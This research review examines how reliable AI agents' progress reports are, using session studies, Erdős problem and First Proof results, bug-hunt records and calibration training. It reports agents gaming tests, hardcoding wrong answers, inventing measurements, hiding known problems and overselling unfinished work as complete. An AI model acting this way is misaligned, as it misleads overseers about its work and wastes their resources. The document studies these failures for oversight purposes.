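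Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from real sessions that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had done the work but overstated what it achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the user didn't get the change they wanted. In another, a software plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

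A search agent could easily make the same kind of mistake. It might confirm that a lemma holds in a special case and report the lemma as proved, or crash a test version of a program and report a bug in the released one. An overseer who checks only whether the agent did the work would miss the mistake, because the agent did run a test and get a result.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). These figures cover only false claims that the user caught and the agent then admitted within the conversation. A false claim that no such paper exists might go unnoticed until someone else found the paper.

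### Overselling in work that is hard to check

Most of these sessions involved ordinary programming, with a developer who could object. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt describes running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long periods on more difficult projects, many of them hard to grade with a program. The agents often skipped the harder parts, reported that they had finished, and listed what they had done in a way that implied nothing was missing. They almost never said they were unsure about the quality of their work.

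For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style that could be interrupted while running. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

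Agents that review other agents' work caught many of these problems, but the write-ups sometimes misled these reviewers. Some missed cheating even when their instructions described that exact kind. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better while achieving less. An overseer who compared several searches by their write-ups might therefore put more money into the worst one.

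This is one expert's experience, without a count of successes and failures. Greenblatt says the projects were unusual and pushed the models close to their limits. People who work closely with an agent on typical programming should, according to Greenblatt, see much less of this. On some kinds of task, the agents cheated well over half the time. We can't infer the rate in everyday use from that figure, but an overnight search for a proof is more like Greenblatt's projects than like a quick change to a web page.

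### Training and the appearance of success

Greenblatt's main explanation is that training rewards work that looks successful. If the graders can't tell whether a difficult task was done well, a confident write-up can earn as much reward as a good result. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that it is easier to reward code that passes tests than an honest report. Such training would give an agent the incentive described in the section on contract theory.

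Yang and colleagues cite a case in which training did have this effect. Researchers trained a model to predict what a computer would return to an agent, and used another model to score the predictions. The model being trained learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. But in another study they cite, a weak grader was harder to fool, and fixed persuasive text that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

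Experiments on "task gaming" published in 2026 tested how agents respond to a visible score. Task gaming means taking actions that look like completing a task without completing it. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required it to say that 7 isn't prime. The model, which could see how its score would be calculated, built in the wrong answer more often when failing one test meant scoring zero than when it would still score five-sixths. Changing the size of the partial credit made no difference, so the deciding factor seemed to be whether the model got any credit at all.

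If that result holds more widely, all-or-nothing scoring encourages false claims of success. But the result comes from one model and a toy problem, and it shows how a trained model reacts to a score, not how training caused that reaction. The session studies can't show the effect of training either, because the researchers had no access to it.

### Making up plausible answers

Another possible cause is a general habit of filling gaps with something plausible. The task-gaming researchers asked many models how to use a command-line tool that didn't exist. Models that invented an answer more often also tended to cheat more on agent tasks. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, since a developer that worked hard on honesty might have reduced both habits separately.

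One case in the same experiments looks like an example of this habit. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds, on a machine too busy to give steady timings. In one run it never measured a time below 150 milliseconds, but reported that the standard speed test had come in under the limit. When the researchers replayed the end of the run 100 times, it invented a result 38 times. An automated reviewer then asked whether the model had checked the speed, and in 109 of 691 replays the model made up measurements in its reply.

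### Stopping early and carrying on too long

A tendency to stop early can lead an agent to describe unfinished work as finished. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task complete just before it ran out of working memory. When a reviewer pointed out missing parts, the model sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt guesses that training penalised long runs or cut them off. Opus 4.6 has five times as much working memory but tended to stop when that memory was only about 50% to 70% full, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

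Other agents keep working too long. *Failure as a Process* found that most failed runs continued long after the agent could no longer succeed. In the chart task, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to reach 150 milliseconds after receiving a message that the project would be deleted and no further work was needed. The difference may be because Greenblatt's projects had no clear end point, while the chart task had an exact target. A proof search also has an exact target, so an overseer may need to worry more about an agent that won't give up than about one that stops too soon.

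### Poor records and other agents' claims

Some false reports look like bookkeeping errors. In one session, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of fourteen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a subtler kind of error by comparing the order of actions in each agent's plan, log and report. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. A proof agent might likewise plan to try four approaches, spend all its time on the second, and report something closer to the original plan.

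The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that any particular report was false. Bookkeeping errors should also lead some agents to report less than they had done. In *AgentSWE*, every contradicted report claimed completion, which suggests a bias towards reporting success. But models in the stage-tag experiments often understated their progress midway through a task. The bias may be strongest at the end, when the agent has to present a result.

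Agents can also pass on each other's mistakes. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent was investigating why an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated that the component doesn't carry audio at all, though neither agent had tested this. Each summary can turn a guess into a stated fact in this way. Greenblatt saw agents get important things wrong, seemingly because another agent's write-up had misled them. In OverclaimBench, main agents also rarely disclosed the files that their helpers had skipped.

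The available evidence can't show how much each cause contributes. Tang and colleagues tried to assign a cause to every episode, but in 48% of misreporting cases they couldn't identify one from the log.

### Do agents mean to mislead?

Some agents overstated their progress after acknowledging a problem in their own reasoning. In one of Transluce's sessions, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then said in its next message that the tests had been converted and put a tick beside them. After GPT-OSS-120B bypassed a required check in the task-gaming experiments, the researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. It acknowledged a problem in its private reasoning in 92% of cases but disclosed one in its answer in only 33%.

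An agent's beliefs about getting caught can also affect whether it cheats. In a rare run of the chart task, DeepSeek v4 Pro reached the target by spoiling the chart's appearance, after noting that the project's automatic checks were switched off. When the researchers went back to a point just before this decision and added a message saying that the checks were on again, the cheating stopped. A message saying that the checks were still off had little or no effect, so the agent wasn't just reacting to a reminder about them.

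Yet the same model behaved differently when timings on the busy machine were unsteady. It convinced itself that the program was probably fast enough, and declared the work ready in 73 of 96 replays. With the checks switched on, it did so in 55 of 57. An agent that knew it had failed should have avoided the check, so this looks more like wishful thinking than a plan to deceive. Its reasoning before most of the invented measurements also contained no plan to mislead anyone, but this is weak evidence that it didn't intend to, because an agent may not write down everything that affects its answer.

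Greenblatt reports never having seen an Anthropic model lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The essay also describes agents that had to output a sentence confirming that they had completed a checklist, and sometimes output it without having completed the checklist. Greenblatt calls that sentence clearly a lie, but doubts that the agents were actively pursuing a goal of deception. The agents readily admitted the truth when asked, which could happen whether or not they meant to deceive. Their admissions show that they could access the information, but not that they had it in mind when they wrote the report.

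An overseer can act on overselling without knowing what the agent intended. Transluce's judge counted a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement from what it had already seen, so most of the 34.7% would fit the definition of a negligent falsehood.

### Predictions of improvement

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts run until April 2027, so neither has been settled. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop abandoning tasks early than that they would stop overselling their work.

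The evidence since then is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 oversold its work in 17% of SWE-chat sessions, about half the 34.5% rate for Opus 4.6, but the newer figure comes from only 46 sessions. In OverclaimBench, from September 2026, newer models still gave misleading reports on most of the reviews they left incomplete. Neither study tests the forecasts directly, because the forecasts concern tasks at the edge of what each new model can do, so a fair test has to use harder tasks as models improve.

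Greenblatt raised the same objection to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin. But according to Greenblatt, it still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. Scores on a fixed set of tasks can also improve just because the tasks have become easy for the model.

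Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to check. Reports of how close a search is to success are that hard to check, so they may be among the last to improve.

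## Public records from mathematics, bug hunting and literature search

An overseer who doesn't trust an agent's forecast can use a base rate instead, but needs a record of how comparable searches ended. Mathematics, bug hunting and literature search all have public records, but each is incomplete. Mathematicians announce proofs far more often than failed attempts. Security teams publish the flaws they report, but rarely the searches that found none. When a literature search misses a paper, nobody knows about the miss until someone comes across the paper.

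### Announced proofs and unreported failures

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao pointed out that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, who cite the lecture, call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. If a company announces ten solved problems, an overseer can't tell whether its agent tried twelve or twelve thousand. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) presents its list of AI-assisted papers on open problems as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of problems solved.

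In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with successes concentrated among the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

Some developers and researchers also disclose how many problems they tried. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on 700 Erdős problems, and it found four new solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a second DeepMind agent, which writes its proofs in Lean, resolved 9 of 353. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simple set of Lean tools and settled 8 of 236 open targets. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examine those results in *On mass-produced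 math*.

| | Problems tried | Reported as solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, new solutions only | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's Lean agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, best model | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Moalla and colleagues | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

The problems and budgets differ too much for these shares to show a trend, and "solved" doesn't mean the same thing in every row. The nine DeepMind results cover parts or versions of seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved. OpenAI describes 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. Counting only the full solutions would make OpenAI's share about 5.9%. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean had checked 42% of the results,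 but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A mismatch of that kind can make a failure look like a success. Moalla and colleagues' agent produced several short disproofs of conjectures that were misstated in Lean. One was a "disproof" of the Poincaré conjecture, whose Lean version lacked a hypothesis. When an agent reports "disproved" in such a case, the report is true only of the Lean statement.

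The Aletheia study also shows how far an agent's approval of its own work can be trusted. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, marked 212 of its 700 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a verdict on 200 of those 212.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
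| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So about 1 in 15 of the answers Aletheia put forward settled the question. The team didn't grade the other 488 answers, so the verifier may also have rejected some good ones. The mathematicians disagreed about the original proof for problem 1051. Four accepted it, but a fifth thought one step was too loose, and they couldn't resolve this by discussion.

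### Sixty-eight conjectures on a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős avoids reporting bias by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked 68 of the site's 652 open problems, choosing conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models solved none.

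Two of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts succeeded, at costs of $218 and $247, so none had succeeded by the $200 mark. An overseer with only these results to go on should have given any one attempt about a 3% chance of success at that point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 10%.

A pricing error then extended the experiment. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. The unsuccessful attempts actually cost about $550 each. Of the 66 that had passed $250 without a proof, one more succeeded, at $405, too late to count towards the score. The agent could check its budget with a tool, but when it had spent $300, the tool showed about $140 still available. It could have reported in good faith that nearly half its budget was left. Effort is usually the easiest part of a progress report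 to check, but checking it requires accurate metering.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with the same model, under varying budgets and configurations. The table combines them with the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
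| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Overall, 14 of these 192 attempts (7%) succeeded, but a forecast of 7% would have been badly wrong for nearly every conjecture in the table. On #126, the agent had no proof after $150 in any of its four attempts, but all four later succeeded. On the 56 others, it also had no proof after $150, and it never found one. A mid-run forecast therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of problem the agent has, and the agent can't infer that from not having a proof yet. The benchmark scored proofs and not forecasts, so we can't learn from it whether the agent could tell which kind it had.

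A failed attempt is also only weak evidence that an agent can't solve a conjecture. An agent with a one in three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The same model may therefore be able to solve some of the 56. The Chao1 formula, applied to the two conjectures solved once and the one solved twice, gives an estimate of about two more solvable conjectures, but this is a rough guess because the counts are so small.

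Long runs sometimes succeed too. Across benchmarks and open problems, Moalla and colleagues accepted proofs from attempts lasting up to 95 hours. On five open Erdős problems, they found that extending one attempt could cost less than starting again, whereas the constraint solvers that got stuck did better with frequent restarts.

The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, an average of about $44,000 each. Anyone who heard only about the $47 run would expect a solution to cost roughly a thousandth of that average.

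The instructions can also affect the outcome. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who have solved several Erdős problems with AI, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they said a problem's answer was unknown, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. An overseer who truthfully describes a conjecture as open may therefore get a weaker search and perhaps an unduly pessimistic report.

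### First Proof

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not published. Every problem has a proof of known length, so an agent that fails can't attribute its failure to the problem being unsolvable.

The first ten problems came out in February 2026. According to The Sociable, the organisers had tried public models on them, and the models confidently produced proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. Once the problems were public, many claimed solutions appeared. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will come up with a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it.

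The developers' own forecasts were much better. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, it named five that it thought had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed a sixth, its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that expert review later supported about five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Aletheia's. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by a third team (Armstrong, Kempe and Munos), reports two problems solved and labels both "under audit".

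OpenAI's forecasts can't be credited to the model alone, because its staff consulted experts, asked the model to expand some arguments and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. The comparison suggests that people who know the field can help a lot in telling correct proofs from incorrect ones when a model is confident about everything, though this takes them a great deal of work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models together solved perhaps eight problems, among thousands of pages of bad proofs. Two common faults, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, are citing a published result as though it were stronger than it is and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

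The organisers didn't grade the first batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second as a more formal benchmark, in which expert referees reviewed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports the internal verdicts of one entrant's system alongside the referees' verdicts. In that system, one agent wrote a proof and another criticised it. If the critic accepted the proof, a fresh critic with no memory of the earlier rounds had to accept it too.

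The referees accepted six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions with at most minor revisions. Schmitt and colleagues describe two notable disagreements between the critics and the referees. On problem 8, the critics accepted a proof that rested on a claim its references didn't support. On problem 3, the critics rejected at every stage a proof that the referees found sound apart from minor revisions. The fresh critic mattered most on problem 10, where it rejected seven incomplete versions that the first critic had accepted.

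Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to judge the bad proof for problem 8. It located the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after seeing the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports. Someone overseeing a real search in progress has neither a human solution nor referees' reports.

The same system also did well on open problems. Researchers reviewed its output on 21 of them and judged 5 solutions complete and 2 promising. Another 8 outputs made useful partial progress, and 4 had no errors but made no progress. The reviewers found no false proof presented as a solution to the stated problem. In the remaining 2 cases, the system had solved an easier version of the problem. The critic is unlikely to catch this because it interprets the problem the same way as the author.

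Claims that no referee has checked can look much better than refereed ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems in the second batch. A model verified nine of those passes, and the tenth was for a partial result.

In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, wrong answers lost points but blank ones didn't. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, an agent should submit only when it thinks its proof is more likely right than wrong. Such a penalty helps only if the agent can tell which of its answers are wrong. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, an entry from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. But every submission from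 Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

### Reported, confirmed and fixed bugs

An agent or a person reports a bug, the software's maintainers confirm it if they can reproduce it or follow the argument, and then they fix it, perhaps months later. "The agent found 500 bugs" could therefore mean that 500 bugs were reported, confirmed or fixed.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total had been fixed. This is weak evidence about whether the reports were right, because an unfixed report may describe a serious flaw that the maintainer has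 been too busy to fix, a harmless flaw, a duplicate or a mistake. But an overseer who is paying to make software safer gets no benefit from a report until somebody acts on it.

The Firefox bug hunt shows that even a confirmed bug may not be the kind the overseer wanted. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which classed 22 as security vulnerabilities and the other 90 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic then had the model try to turn the vulnerabilities into working exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. At the start of every attempt, the model could have truthfully reported a confirmed vulnerability, but that report would have been a poor guide to whether the attempt would produce an exploit.

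When anyone can submit reports for a reward, false ones can overwhelm the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg writes that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. The maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than twenty. Stenberg blames AI-generated reports for much of the change, although nobody can tell exactly which reports a model wrote.

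The bounty's incentives resemble the ones in the section on contract theory. Sending a report takes almost no effort, there is no fine for a false one, and a real one can earn hundreds or thousands of dollars. It is therefore profitable to send a report that has a 3% chance of being right, even though the maintainers have to spend time checking it.

### What "no bug found" establishes

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 model a section of the Linux kernel that contained a known vulnerability and repeating the request 100 times. The model found the vulnerability in 8 runs. It produced 28 false alarms, and in most of the other runs it reported no bug. When Heelan supplied several times as much code, the model found the vulnerability in 1 of 100 runs.

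Newer models have long since replaced o3 and would surely do better on this flaw, but the calculation still applies to any flaw that a model finds only occasionally. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the code contains a flaw like this one, and that each run has an 8% chance of finding it.

| Runs without finding the flaw | Chance that it is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 48% |
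| 10 | 30% |
| 36 | 5% |

One run that reports "no bug found" is only weak evidence that the code has no bug. If each run had a 1% chance of finding an existing bug, as with the larger amount of code, it would take about 300 runs to bring the chance that they all miss it down to 5%.

Those runs would also produce false alarms. At Heelan's rates, 36 runs on the flawed code would yield about 3 correct reports and 10 wrong ones, so a report would have a 22% chance of being right. In practice, most code that an agent examines won't contain such a flaw. If one section in ten does, and false alarms are as common in clean code as in flawed code, that chance falls to about 3%. This is in the same range as curl's figure for 2025, even though the model still finds the real flaw in 8% of its runs on flawed code.

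Some reports that look like false alarms describe real flaws. In the runs on the larger amount of code, o3 described a second, previously unknown vulnerability. A program that scored each run only on the known flaw would have marked that report as wrong.

Even 36 clean runs are no evidence against flaws the model can't recognise at all, like those Claude Opus 4.6 kept missing in the test by Tal and colleagues. Ruling out a type of bug takes a proof that covers every possible input, and the proof applies only to the property it states.

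Public records offer little help in judging reports that a search found nothing. Vulnerability databases list flaws that somebody found, and a security team has no obvious place to publish a search that found none. By the time someone finds a flaw in code that an agent reported as clean, the agent's report has usually been forgotten. An overseer who wants to know how often such reports are correct has to save them and compare them with flaws disclosed later by others.

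### Finding a paper and solving a problem

Literature searches have produced the best-documented confusion between two kinds of success. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the Erdős problems website and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. ChatGPT found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others, according to Scientific American.

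Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers he hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post. The searches had worked well. The error was reading "open" as "unsolved" when it meant only that Bloom knew of no solution.

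By February 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly by finding earlier work. An old paper is as good as a new proof for an overseer who wants to know whether a question is still open. But although finding ten such papers would be a reason to trust an agent with more literature searches, it would be no reason to expect the agent to prove the next conjecture.

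The opposite mistake is to present a proof as new when it is already in print. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős problem 333, claiming that this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted to having made the same mistake before. Aletheia had already found the 1977 solution, but Feng and colleagues hadn't yet published their results.

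### "No such paper exists"

Anyone who calls a proof new is claiming that no earlier one exists. The Aletheia study gives a rough idea of how often that claim is wrong. Of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered correctly, it found a published solution to 5 and gave its own argument for the other 8. People later found earlier solutions to 4 of those 8, so at least half of the arguments that might have been called new were not the first.

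The mathematicians checking the results made similar errors. Their count of new solutions had fallen from nine to five by the time they first published the paper, and it fell to four in a revision a few days later. The reductions all came from finding earlier solutions in the literature, not from mathematical mistakes. These solutions surfaced both through checks with outside experts and through the paper's publication.

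Some of those solutions were in places where few people would look. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall gives, in passing, a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Searching for a problem's name, or for papers that cite it, would not turn up a solution that predates the problem.

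The risk is probably lower for famous conjectures than these failures suggest. Feng and colleagues think that earlier solutions keep appearing because the problems are obscure and the solutions so simple that nobody thought them worth announcing. A proof of a well-known conjecture would have attracted attention. A report that no such paper exists is therefore more reliable for questions that many experts have followed than for neglected ones, where an agent's search would be most useful.

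Feng and colleagues checked the logs to make sure that Aletheia hadn't copied its four rediscovered proofs from papers it had open, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". In that case, an agent could truthfully report that it had found no earlier proof while reproducing one, and its transcript wouldn't show the source. A Lean check wouldn't detect this, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

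People who choose problems with care also miss existing answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to check that each one was still open. A second review removed a problem in group theory whose answer was already in the literature. The First Proof team tested its first ten problems on language models to make sure no answers were available. Within days, somebody found a partial proof of one problem in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medalist who had posed it.

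### Whether search tools admit that they found nothing

In those cases, experts examined the searches afterwards. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, journalism researchers at Columbia University, ran a larger and simpler test in March 2025 for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results.

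The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. ChatGPT's search tool misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 of its answers, and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. All eight tools are now out of date, so the error rates no longer apply. But the contrast between ChatGPT and Copilot shows that an overseer can't interpret "not found" without knowing how readily a particular tool gives that answer. If a tool often declines, "not found" may mean only that its first few searches failed.

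Every article in that test existed, so declining was never the right answer, though it was better than giving a false citation. Testing whether agents can correctly report that no such paper exists also requires questions for which there is no source. The closest experiment described earlier is by Guo and colleagues, in which agents asked to work from a nonexistent file often wrote the file themselves. An overseer can easily expose a fabricated paper by asking for a copy.

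A false "nothing found" is harder to catch because the agent's record lists the queries it ran but not the ones it didn't think of. Aletheia's results suggest treating a report that a solution exists differently from a report that none was found. A mathematician could check a cited solution by opening the paper, but when Aletheia cited none, experts spent weeks checking that answer, and their count of new solutions was still falling after they published it.

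## Remedies that have been tested

An overseer can't tell from a base rate in public records which particular searches will succeed. The agent's own forecasts would be more useful if developers could train agents to forecast accurately.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this training on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

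1. At every step, the agent writes its next action and its estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the whole attempt will succeed.
2. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and each attempt succeeds or fails.
3. Every step inherits the outcome of its attempt, *Y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nobody judges whether the step itself was a good one.
4. A step with a stated chance of *c* earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is one minus the Brier score of that forecast.
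5. The training program compares each step's reward with the average for the same task, and each attempt's outcome with the task's success rate. It then adjusts the model to make better-than-average steps more likely.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Suppose that chance is 20%. The last column shows what would happen if the reward were 1 − |*c* − *Y*| instead.

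| Stated chance | Reward after a success | Reward after a failure | Average reward | Average under the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Under the other rule, the agent does best by stating a 0% chance of success whenever its true chance is below half, so a reader could not tell a search with a 2% chance from one with a 40% chance.

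Adding a small bonus to a proper scoring rule can mean that honest forecasts no longer score best. Hathidara gave two of the four trained agents a bonus of 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), which is largest when the forecast *c* is 50%, to stop forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 100%. This bonus makes (2*p* + 0.4)/2.8 the best forecast for a true chance of *p*, so an agent with a 20% chance of success should report 29%. Those two agents finished with a calibration error of about 0.115, compared with about 0.054 for the other two, which had a bonus for forecasts that differed from the task's average. This fits the calculation, but Hathidara trained each agent only once.

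### What the agent learned

All four versions had a much lower calibration error than the untrained agent, whose error was 0.42. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always forecast 5.7% would have had a calibration error near zero.

Forecasts from the first three steps of each attempt are a better test, because an overseer wants the warning early. About 20% of those steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.161 (lower is better). The untrained agent scored 0.229. The trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, only slightly better than the constant forecast.

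The trained agents got better at telling successes from failures. Their AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before training.

To find out what the agents had learned, Hathidara separated the ability to recognise which tasks the agent tends to fail from the ability to recognise which of several attempts at the same task is going badly.

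| AUROC over the first three steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Neither change is large, and only one of the four agents improved significantly at ranking tasks. The clearest gain came at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. The AUROC across all attempts rose there from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but the agents still couldn't tell attempts at the same task apart. In a second game, TextWorld, training helped the agent distinguish attempts in the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

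An agent that recognises hard tasks could help an overseer choose which of fifty conjectures to fund. Once someone is already paying for a proof search, they have more need of one that notices when the search has gone wrong.

Hathidara also found that the step number alone predicted success over whole attempts at least as well as the trained forecasts did. The success rates imply that failed attempts ran about four times as long as successful ones, so most late steps came from failed attempts. An agent's falling forecast may therefore add little information beyond the step number. In the first three steps, however, only the trained forecasts were useful.

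This method needs many finished attempts, some of them successful. If an agent trained only on open conjectures and failed at all of them, it would get the highest reward by always forecasting 0%. Developers would have to train it on problems with known solutions and hope that its calibration carried over to open ones.

### Whether calibration carries over

In an experiment on single questions, Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence, whether or not the answer was correct. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, or 0.64 for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and 0.09 for one that is 30% likely. It scores highest by giving its most likely answer with an accurate confidence.

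The reward needs the point for correctness. Without it, an answer with an honest 80% confidence would lose 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. A search agent could then give up at once and correctly forecast failure. Some proper scoring rules have this problem even when correct answers earn a point. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, an answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that the combined reward works for the Brier score and, with suitable weights, for any other proper rule with bounded penalties.

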